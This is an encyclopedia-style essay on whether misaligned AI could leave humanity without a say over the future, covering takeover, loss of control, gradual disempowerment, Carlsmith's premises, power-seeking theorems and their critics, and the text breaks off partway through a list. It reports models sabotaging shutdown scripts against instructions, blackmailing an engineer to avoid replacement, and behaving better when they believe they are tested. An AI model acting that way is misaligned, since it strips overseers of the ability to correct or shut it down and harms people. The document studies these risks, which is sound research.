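# Whether humanity loses its say over the future when AI goals differ from human goals

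## What it means for humanity to be sidelined

Human sidelining, which most of the literature calls human disempowerment, is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which people lose the practical ability to shape large decisions about the future. This could happen even if people remained alive, healthy and rich. Researchers disagree about how likely it is, whether it would take an attack by AI systems, and to some extent whether it would be bad. The dispute arises because developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, and it is unclear how much influence people would keep if very capable systems ended up with other goals.

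The worry that machines will take control is about as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing said in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that we should expect this to happen at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although the machines in it never take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, two other founders of computing, raised similar concerns. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gave one of the best-known versions of the idea, comparing humanity's position with that of gorillas. The ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that became human, and whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on what humans decide, even though few humans hate them. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas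 never got to design, train or switch off their successors, but it shows how a species can lose its say to a more capable one that is mostly concerned with other things.

### The basic terms

An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old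 place.

Neither of those systems aimed to hurt anyone. A *non-hostile* AI likewise does not seek harm to people as an end in itself, though its actions may harm or exclude them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, because the danger depends on what a system pursues, what actions are open to it and whether people can still intervene.

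*Takeover* means that AI systems seize effectively all power against the will of humans. It is an event that can leave people sidelined, but they could also end up in that condition without a takeover. *Extinction* means that no living humans remain. It would end human influence, but people could also lose their influence and survive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each outcome needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions is not enough to show that it could reach a population scattered over the whole planet.

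*Loss of control* is the least consistently defined of these terms. In their main text, Bengio and colleagues apply it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary instead requires that there be "no clear path" to regaining it. If a government could stop a runaway system only by cutting a continent's electricity for a month, the case would meet the first definition but not the second, because the path would be extremely costly but clear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets the glossary definition beside a broader one from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control in this sense could involve a single model and last only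 an afternoon.

Bengio and colleagues also limit their chapter on loss of control to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. They exclude *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, with some thinking it implausible and others taking even extinction seriously. That finding therefore covers only part of what sidelining could involve.

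"Loss of control" is also ambiguous about what people would lose control of. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most definitions concern control of the AI, when people care about getting what they want. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through enough disruption, even if no AI gains it, and they might keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling the AI. Humanity is sidelined when it loses control, in this wider sense, over its largest decisions.

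### Living well without a say

Influence and welfare are easy to confuse because they usually go together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay well off but have less and less influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with an economic boom. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people live comfortably on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. Almost all economic activity shifts to things like vast computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose. They compare this to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work, spread cultural knowledge and build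 ties between tribes. These cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they remain marginal within the states that surround them.

Absolute disempowerment could arise even in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, even while entertainment stayed cheap and plentiful.

Welfare can also collapse while people keep their influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe with extraordinary mortality could still leave the survivors with a workable route to recovery. Those survivors would be far worse off than the comfortable citizens of the boom, but they could still shape the future. Whether the comfortable citizens have lost something important is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version an enormous loss of human potential, but say the cultural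 version is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

### From AI power to human disempowerment

Much writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI systems could gain vast power, and then treats human disempowerment as the obvious consequence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines whether disempowerment would follow. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing.

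What it means for humanity to be sidelined depends on what "power" means. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. *Power-over* is the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise wouldn't. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the wealth it brings, and everyone whose health improves gains some too. Illegitimate power-over, however, disempowers the person it is held over.

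Even if AI gains power, it doesn't follow that humans will lose it. The reason to expect AI to gain power is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will seek them. That claim is about power-to, whereas one side's gain is the other's loss only for illegitimate power-over.

Bales distinguishes three things that people might suffer:

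- *Domination*: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties.
- *Disenfranchisement*: people lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is very nearly what sidelining means here, and severe incapacitation resembles the absolute disempowerment of Kulveit and colleagues.

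AI power might lead to any of these if AI systems take control of people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales thinks this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. The systems must be strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to have some use for human work or some reason to fear human resistance, and there may never be a system that meets both conditions. Force must also work better than trade. People under attack would retaliate, with help from whatever AI they still controlled and perhaps from rival systems, so an AI might do better by trading.

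The other possibility is that an AI gathering resources for its own purposes takes what people need, whether or not they are useful or threatening to it, so the Goldilocks zone is irrelevant here. Bales cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. This possibility depends on the scope of the AI's goal. A stock-trading system that must advise on one trade within the next minute needs few resources. A system built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could use any amount. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such *broadly scoped* goals.

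Bales also describes a milder case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. People would have full control over their own society but no say in the broad course of events. He leaves it partly open whether that should count as disempowerment.

Bales concludes with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of those will have broadly scoped goals, humans will lack the control needed to make those goals compatible with human flourishing, and the goals will favour seeking power. Three concern the ability to win: such systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The last three concern the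 setting: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gain power in ways that deprive others of it. The case doesn't need all ten claims, and the outcome would not be certain even if they were all true. Bales judges the case fairly strong if the most worried writers are right about their assumptions, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions still speculative.

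Bales's analysis leaves an important gap. He sets aside the possibility that many systems with narrow goals might together crowd people out without any of them aiming to, and says that modelling it would take a paper of its own. His account relies most on the claim that AI goals are broad in scope, but humanity might be sidelined in this way even if that claim is false.

### When the loss is permanent

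*Delegation* means letting an AI make a kind of decision that people used to make while keeping the formal right to reclaim it. Nobody thinks a city has been sidelined because it lets software time its traffic lights. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore propose that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI is not enough by itself, and neither is a temporary interruption of control.

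They write the two parts as separate quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at a given time. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that, given some hazardous process, people avoid permanently losing that influence, so the probability of permanent loss is $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. There is no agreed way to measure either. The notation is still useful because a low $H_{\text{agency}}$ doesn't imply a low $Q_{\text{agency}}$. A society could rely on AI for nearly everything and keep a good chance of changing course.

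The word "realistic" matters a lot in this test because people can hold formal authority without usable influence. A parliament, for example, might keep the legal right to overrule the AI that runs its power grid but have nobody left who could run the grid any other way. The test is hard to apply while events are under way, since failure to regain influence by some date does not prove that people never could. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a classification by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that also considers duration, in which "strict" loss of control has to be both severe and persistent.

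### Three meanings of "by default"

People on several sides of the debate argue about whether sidelining is the "default" outcome, and they don't all mean the same thing.

The phrase sometimes describes what happens if nobody intervenes. It can also mean the most probable outcome, allowing for human countermeasures, or what differing goals imply by themselves, without assumptions about capability, numbers or opportunity.

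The ozone layer shows that what would happen if nobody acted can be very different from what will probably happen. In 1974 scientists proposed that industrial chemicals could destroy stratospheric ozone. The damage would have continued if nobody had acted, but governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out. A person who said in 1974 that the damage would continue without action, and that governments would probably act, would have been right on both counts.

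Kulveit and colleagues mostly use "by default" in the no-action sense, as when they write that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. They move towards a claim about probability when they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Arguments for a sudden takeover have a different form. Chin (2025) observes in an earlier solo paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, that they typically present catastrophe as the default once someone builds a superintelligence and certain assumptions hold, without spelling out the physical steps. This is close to a claim about what goals imply, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Bales's ten claims suggest that differing goals alone do little to settle the outcome.

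### Four routes

In a *violent seizure*, AI systems take power by force. Chin offers the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a historical analogue for sudden loss of control. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition raised its share of the vote to 44 percent, and a 17-year dictatorship followed. The coup was carried out entirely by humans, but it shows how quickly a covertly coordinated group can overthrow an established order from within.

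A *bloodless seizure* also happens against people's will, but without killing. Bales mentions economic levers and social manipulation as ways AI systems could gain power over humans without force. Both kinds of seizure count as takeover.

In *gradual disempowerment*, or gradual replacement, people lose influence as they become less useful, without any seizure of power. Firms, governments and audiences turn to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold out fall behind. Even when the process is slow, it can produce sudden shocks. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices plunged and rebounded in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion. The shift to high-speed automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years.

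Finally, *handover* is a deliberate human decision to give AI lasting control over society's direction. Unlike people who delegate, those who choose handover don't expect to reverse the decision. It also matters who decides. Bengio and colleagues note that some people might direct an AI to undermine human control because they think humans should have less of it. If a few engineers did that in secret, everyone else would experience a takeover.

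These routes could combine. People might delegate so much for commercial reasons that a later seizure of power would need hardly any force. This is why Bales counts voluntary transfers of power among the claims that support the case for takeover.

### The five views

There are five main positions in this debate. Joe Carlsmith and others argue that sufficiently capable AI systems with goals unlike human ones may well take control, because control would help them achieve almost any goal. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI ever seeks power. Some people expect law and trade to keep humans included, because they think AI systems would have their own reasons to respect property and deal peacefully. Others expect people to notice that they are losing influence and resist while they still can. Still others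 think handing control to AI could be a good outcome if the successor is worthy of it.

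## The view that an AI with other goals will take control

People who expect an AI takeover think a very capable system would take control, even without being hostile, if it pursued a goal that people did not intend. They reason that people own things the system could use and can interfere with what it does. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win, not because it dislikes the opponent. MIRI expects a misaligned *superintelligence*, an AI that far surpasses humans at every kind of mental work, to treat people the same way.

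The argument starts from companies' demand for AI systems that can finish long projects. Long projects keep going wrong, so a system that finishes them has to keep finding ways around obstacles. Suppose its goal is to get a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is a person who wants to switch the system off or give it a different goal, because either change would make the ball less likely to reach the top. The system could treat people as obstacles without having an instinct for self-preservation, as long as it was good at working out what would stop it.

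This would matter little if the AI's goal were a good one, but MIRI thinks it very probably would not be. Current training methods reward behaviour that developers can observe, and developers cannot reliably install a particular goal or check that it is there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured whatever left the most descendants but gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

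In Bales's account, a superintelligence with a goal unrelated to human goals might take resources that people need. It might also want to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Even if it neither needed their resources nor feared them, its industry might heat or pollute the planet until people could no longer live there. MIRI suggests that its abilities would at least match those of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, each doing about 200 years of thinking per week.

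MIRI's research leaders call human extinction the default outcome, meaning that they put its probability above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure doesn't include futures in which humans survive but lose their influence. It is a judgement about the whole argument, so it is hard to tell how much each step contributes to it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a more cautious version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided it into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which have three properties: *advanced* capability at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; the ability to make and carry out *plans*; and *strategic* awareness, meaning they understand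 what power over people would let them do.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
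| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the 65 percent for premise 1 on his own forecast of AI progress. He gave premise 2 a high probability because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many tasks. His main doubt was that companies might do the same work with collections of specialised systems that together don't form an APS system.

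He found premise 3 the hardest to think about. A system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually encounter, and training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. But a misaligned system might behave well until after its release. Developers might also deploy a system they had doubts about because it was very profitable or they feared falling behind.

If premise 3 is true, serious accidents become likely, since someone will probably take the risk and put pressure on others to follow. Carlsmith still put premise 4 at only 65 percent, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Premise 4 sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He put premise 5 at 40 percent because damage on that scale is still far short of the loss of all human influence, although he thought a world with that much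 damage would already be in dire trouble.

In premise 6, an *existential catastrophe* is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith was thinking of disempowerment that nobody chose. He allowed that sharing power with AI might eventually be right if people chose it with full knowledge.

The product is about 5 percent, which can make him seem more confident that APS systems would be safe than he was. If the first three premises are true, his figures imply a 26 percent chance that humanity permanently loses its influence (0.65 × 0.40). The total is much lower largely because he was unsure whether anyone would build such systems by 2070 and whether safe ones would be so much harder to make.

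Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his numbers. When he put in low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. People also hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He conceded that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that AI systems could cause by seeking power even if one of the premises were false.

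In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic. In late 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about this kind of risk than he believed the median view at the company to be.

The philosopher Leonard Dung gave a shorter version of the argument in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* (2024). He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that someone will build it because of competition and poor coordination. He expects some of these systems to be misaligned, since alignment is hard and many groups may build them. The misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity because doing so would serve a wide range of goals. If an AI capable of disempowering humanity tries to do so, he concludes, it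 will succeed. Dung's argument ends at disempowerment, so it needs no counterpart to Carlsmith's sixth premise. His final steps mostly discount the possibility that an AI would gain from taking control but not try, or would try and fail.

### Why so many goals might favour power

Both arguments rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of it in 2012. For example, a system that designs bridges and one that sells shoes will both do better if they keep running, keep their present goals and have more money and computing power. The idea is meant to let people predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goal.

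Sceptics replied that this only projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each, set by a *reward function*. An *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

A simplified version of their example shows how the result works. An agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and settle in either state A or state B. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, A or B has the highest reward, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, even though none of the six reward functions rewards survival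 itself. If the room had a thousand places to settle, shutdown would be the best choice in only one case out of 1,001.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the rewards of shutdown and A, which makes entering the room the best choice. This pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with a different one that favours the room, so at least as many favour the room as favour shutdown. Some others favour the room only because of B, which adds to the room's total. Turner and colleagues show that the same holds whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, under certain conditions on how the agent can move around.

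They also define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values the future compared with the present. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two such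 numbers.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. So avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments, and no real AI system is optimal. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends it to many other ways of making decisions. The extended result applies, roughly, when changing a decision-maker's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function used to train them. They may not optimise it, and much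 of the worry about misalignment is that training produces goals different from the reward.

Power in this sense is what Bales calls power-to, so one agent can gain it without another losing any. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources, leaving less for others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

### From useful to catastrophic

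The most systematic recent objection comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably seek power.
- They would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

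The takeover argument needs the claim that an AI would try to take control, but the usual defence of instrumental convergence supports only the claim that power would be useful for many goals. Thorstad says more money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI with several goals might likewise accept that power would be useful and still not seize it, because doing so would conflict too much with its other goals.

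Thorstad then argues that the theorem does not close this gap. It most directly shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it gives little reason to think an AI would try.

He also doubts that counting reward functions is a good guide to behaviour. Suppose developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If counting reward functions were a good guide, developers could therefore solve the problem by offering AI systems a large enough Dreamland. It seems more likely that an intelligent agent would see all those states as much the same, so we could infer little about its choice from how many there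 are. The same would be true of the many states that an agent gives up by shutting down.

The deeper difficulty is that an agent acts on the reward function it has. In the example above, an agent that values shutdown at 3 will shut down, even though four of the six possible reward functions would have led it to do something else. Those other functions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't mean he came close to wanting to harm her, because his values didn't come from his upbringing at random. An AI's goals don't come from its training at random either.

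This objection seems right about the theorem, but defenders of the takeover argument don't need to assume that an AI's goals are random. MIRI claims that training selects for behaviour and leaves the underlying goal poorly controlled, so most of the goals consistent with good behaviour in training would be dangerous in a superintelligence. The real disagreement is about how closely training ties an AI's goals to human ones.

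Thorstad thinks AI goals will be close enough to human goals to avoid a takeover. He regards some misalignment as almost inevitable, but not all of it is dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would threaten no one. The takeover argument requires a system that has little objection to disempowering humanity, or has another goal strong enough to outweigh that objection. Thorstad considers Stuart Russell's scenario in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons.

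This is decent evidence against the worry that an AI will take its instructions too literally, but weak evidence about what an AI will want, because a system can answer an ethics question correctly without caring about ethics. MIRI makes this point and considers literal-mindedness a lesser problem than its main worry, which is that a system will understand what people want and pursue something else.

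Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, raised a related objection in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). An agent can pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to further it. For example, a head teacher may work for years to improve her pupils' exam results without looking into bribing the examiners or taking over the exam board. Companies have good reason to build AI systems that pursue goals persistently, but it is less clear that they have reason to build ones that take every such opportunity.

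MIRI would answer that the same abilities produce both persistence on hard problems and the search for every useful opportunity, and that what looks like power-seeking in one setting looks like "good hustle" in another. This is partly right, because a system that reliably gets around unexpected obstacles must consider options its designers didn't foresee. But Stockfish, MIRI's own example of relentlessness, is relentless only in searching legal chess moves and never tries to get a faster computer. Who is right depends on what a particular AI could do and how it would judge each option.

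### When seizing power would be worth it

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) admits that his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He argues that predicting whether an AI will seek power requires comparing all its options, not just showing that some part of its motivation gives it some reason to do so.

Carlsmith first describes the kind of system that could seek power. Its plans must drive its behaviour, it must stick to them, and it must know enough about the world to notice that seizing power is possible. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for a plan that takes a year. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of these conditions by default, because people want agents that can run projects and companies. He is less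 sure about long time horizons, since many commercial tasks are short.

The AI must then prefer its best "rogue" option to its best alternative. That depends on how much it wants what power would bring, how much it objects to the means, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it simply cooperated. Cooperation might include striking a bargain with people. In symbols, going rogue is the better choice when

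$$pS+(1-p)F>C$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $S$ the value of success after allowing for any objection to the means, $F$ the value of failure and $C$ the value of cooperating. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 90. It will go rogue only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If failure is worth −100, because people would retrain or delete it, the chance must be above 95 percent. And if it objects to the means so strongly that success is worth only 80, it will not go rogue even if success is certain.

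Developers can therefore both shape what an AI wants and limit what it can do. Carlsmith compares this with crime, which societies reduce by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Neither method of controlling AI has to work perfectly if the two work together.

In this framework, the older argument is strongest if a superintelligence could take over easily and in many different ways. Then $p$ would be close to 1, and the consequences of failure would hardly matter. The system could also choose a method that avoided whatever it objected to. An AI trained never to lie, for example, might find a way to take over without lying. Even a slight preference for having control would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position if AI abilities grew very fast. He doesn't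 think it obvious, because other capable systems would already exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and watch for misbehaviour. But those systems might themselves join a takeover or stop following instructions, which limits his optimism.

In Thorstad's bank example, he stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so his objections to the means and the harm are what stop him. Many people have such objections, but no human has ever had thousands of safe and easy routes to world power to search for one that those objections don't rule out. Whether an AI's objections would still restrain it in that position depends on whether training gives it real concern for people or only a list of forbidden acts.

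The speed of progress matters for the same reason, though people who share many of MIRI's concerns disagree about how much. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter said that takeover would look about three times less likely if AI systems stayed near human level for three years before clearly surpassing us, because people would have time to study those systems and use them for safety work. Another replied that a dragon able to burn down a city poses the same problem whether it takes a day or a decade to grow up, because at some point its keepers have to rely on what they learned when it was small. The first commenter answered that this shows only that the situation will change, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will fail, one has to identify something about the change that would break them. Both sides take seriously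 one possibility, that an AI may behave well only until it is able to win.

### What tests of AI models have found

The best-known experiments on this question test whether models resist shutdown or replacement. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they could finish. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the script even when told not to. In some versions of the test, this happened up to 97 percent of the time.

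Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in 2025 and concluded that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade also found that the rate of resistance depended heavily on wording. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions.

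If the models interfered in order to finish their maths problems, the experiment gives no evidence that they wanted to survive. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on a desire to survive. A system that disables a shutdown script so that it can finish its task is behaving as the ball-and-hill example predicts. The effect of clearer instructions supports Thorstad's view, since it suggests that the drive to finish gives way easily to other considerations. Disabling a script to finish some maths problems is also very far from seeking power over people.

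Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails said that its replacement shared its values, the model still tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. The testers had deliberately left it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

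A follow-up by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, so the behaviour was not specific to one company's training. These rates are weak evidence of how often models would use blackmail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to elicit it.

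It is also unclear whether the models took the situation seriously. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This is evidence against the sceptical explanation that the model was only playing the villain in a contrived story, since we would then expect more blackmail when it thought the story was fake. The result also means that a model may behave well in a test partly because it believes it is being tested.

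The evidence on gathering resources is more about whether AI systems can do it than whether they would. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested skills that a system would need to copy itself and keep running without permission, such as obtaining computing power and money. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 families of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. The researchers had asked it to do these things, so its success does not show that it would do them unprompted.

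All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests mostly concern the early conditions in Carlsmith's framework. The tests suggest that models can form harmful plans to protect a goal or avoid replacement, at least in staged situations. They can't show what a system would do with a real and reliable path to power, because none of the tested models had one. MIRI argues that no test could show this, since a capable system with bad intentions would behave well until it could win. If MIRI is right, a bad result is stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety.

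## The view that people lose influence without any AI seeking power

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if nobody ever builds an AI that would seize control if it could. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they cannot run without people's work, and that this will change once AI does most of the work better or more cheaply. They published the argument in January 2025, and a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

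### Christiano's two failures

The best-known forerunner is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, doubted that a malicious AI would suddenly overpower its creators. He described two failures he thought more realistic, one slow and one sudden.

The slow failure comes from the limits of trial and error, which works well when results are quick and easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. There is no such test for what helps Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps people persuade Bob much more than it helps him make that decision.

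Christiano expected the things institutions measure to diverge from the things people care about. A police force that has to reduce complaints can prevent crime, but it can also hide its failures and intimidate the people who complain. Companies can raise profits by manipulating customers. Investors might try to use their growing profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. At first people would spot such problems and improve the measures. Later, doing so would become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would leave it to trial and error as well.

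People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper".

In the sudden failure, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock gives them a chance to stop cooperating. This scenario is much closer to the takeover argument, but the slow failure makes it easier, since a society that has automated its army and civil service has little to fall back on. It might not involve violence, because military leaders could simply find that their orders are no longer carried out.

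On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He imagined them delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees", which together would be much more powerful than humans. People would have no other way to get the work done, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose going back.

Christiano described what might happen if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume this failure, and look to the institutions that use AI to explain why people would lose influence.

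### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make their case in six claims:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
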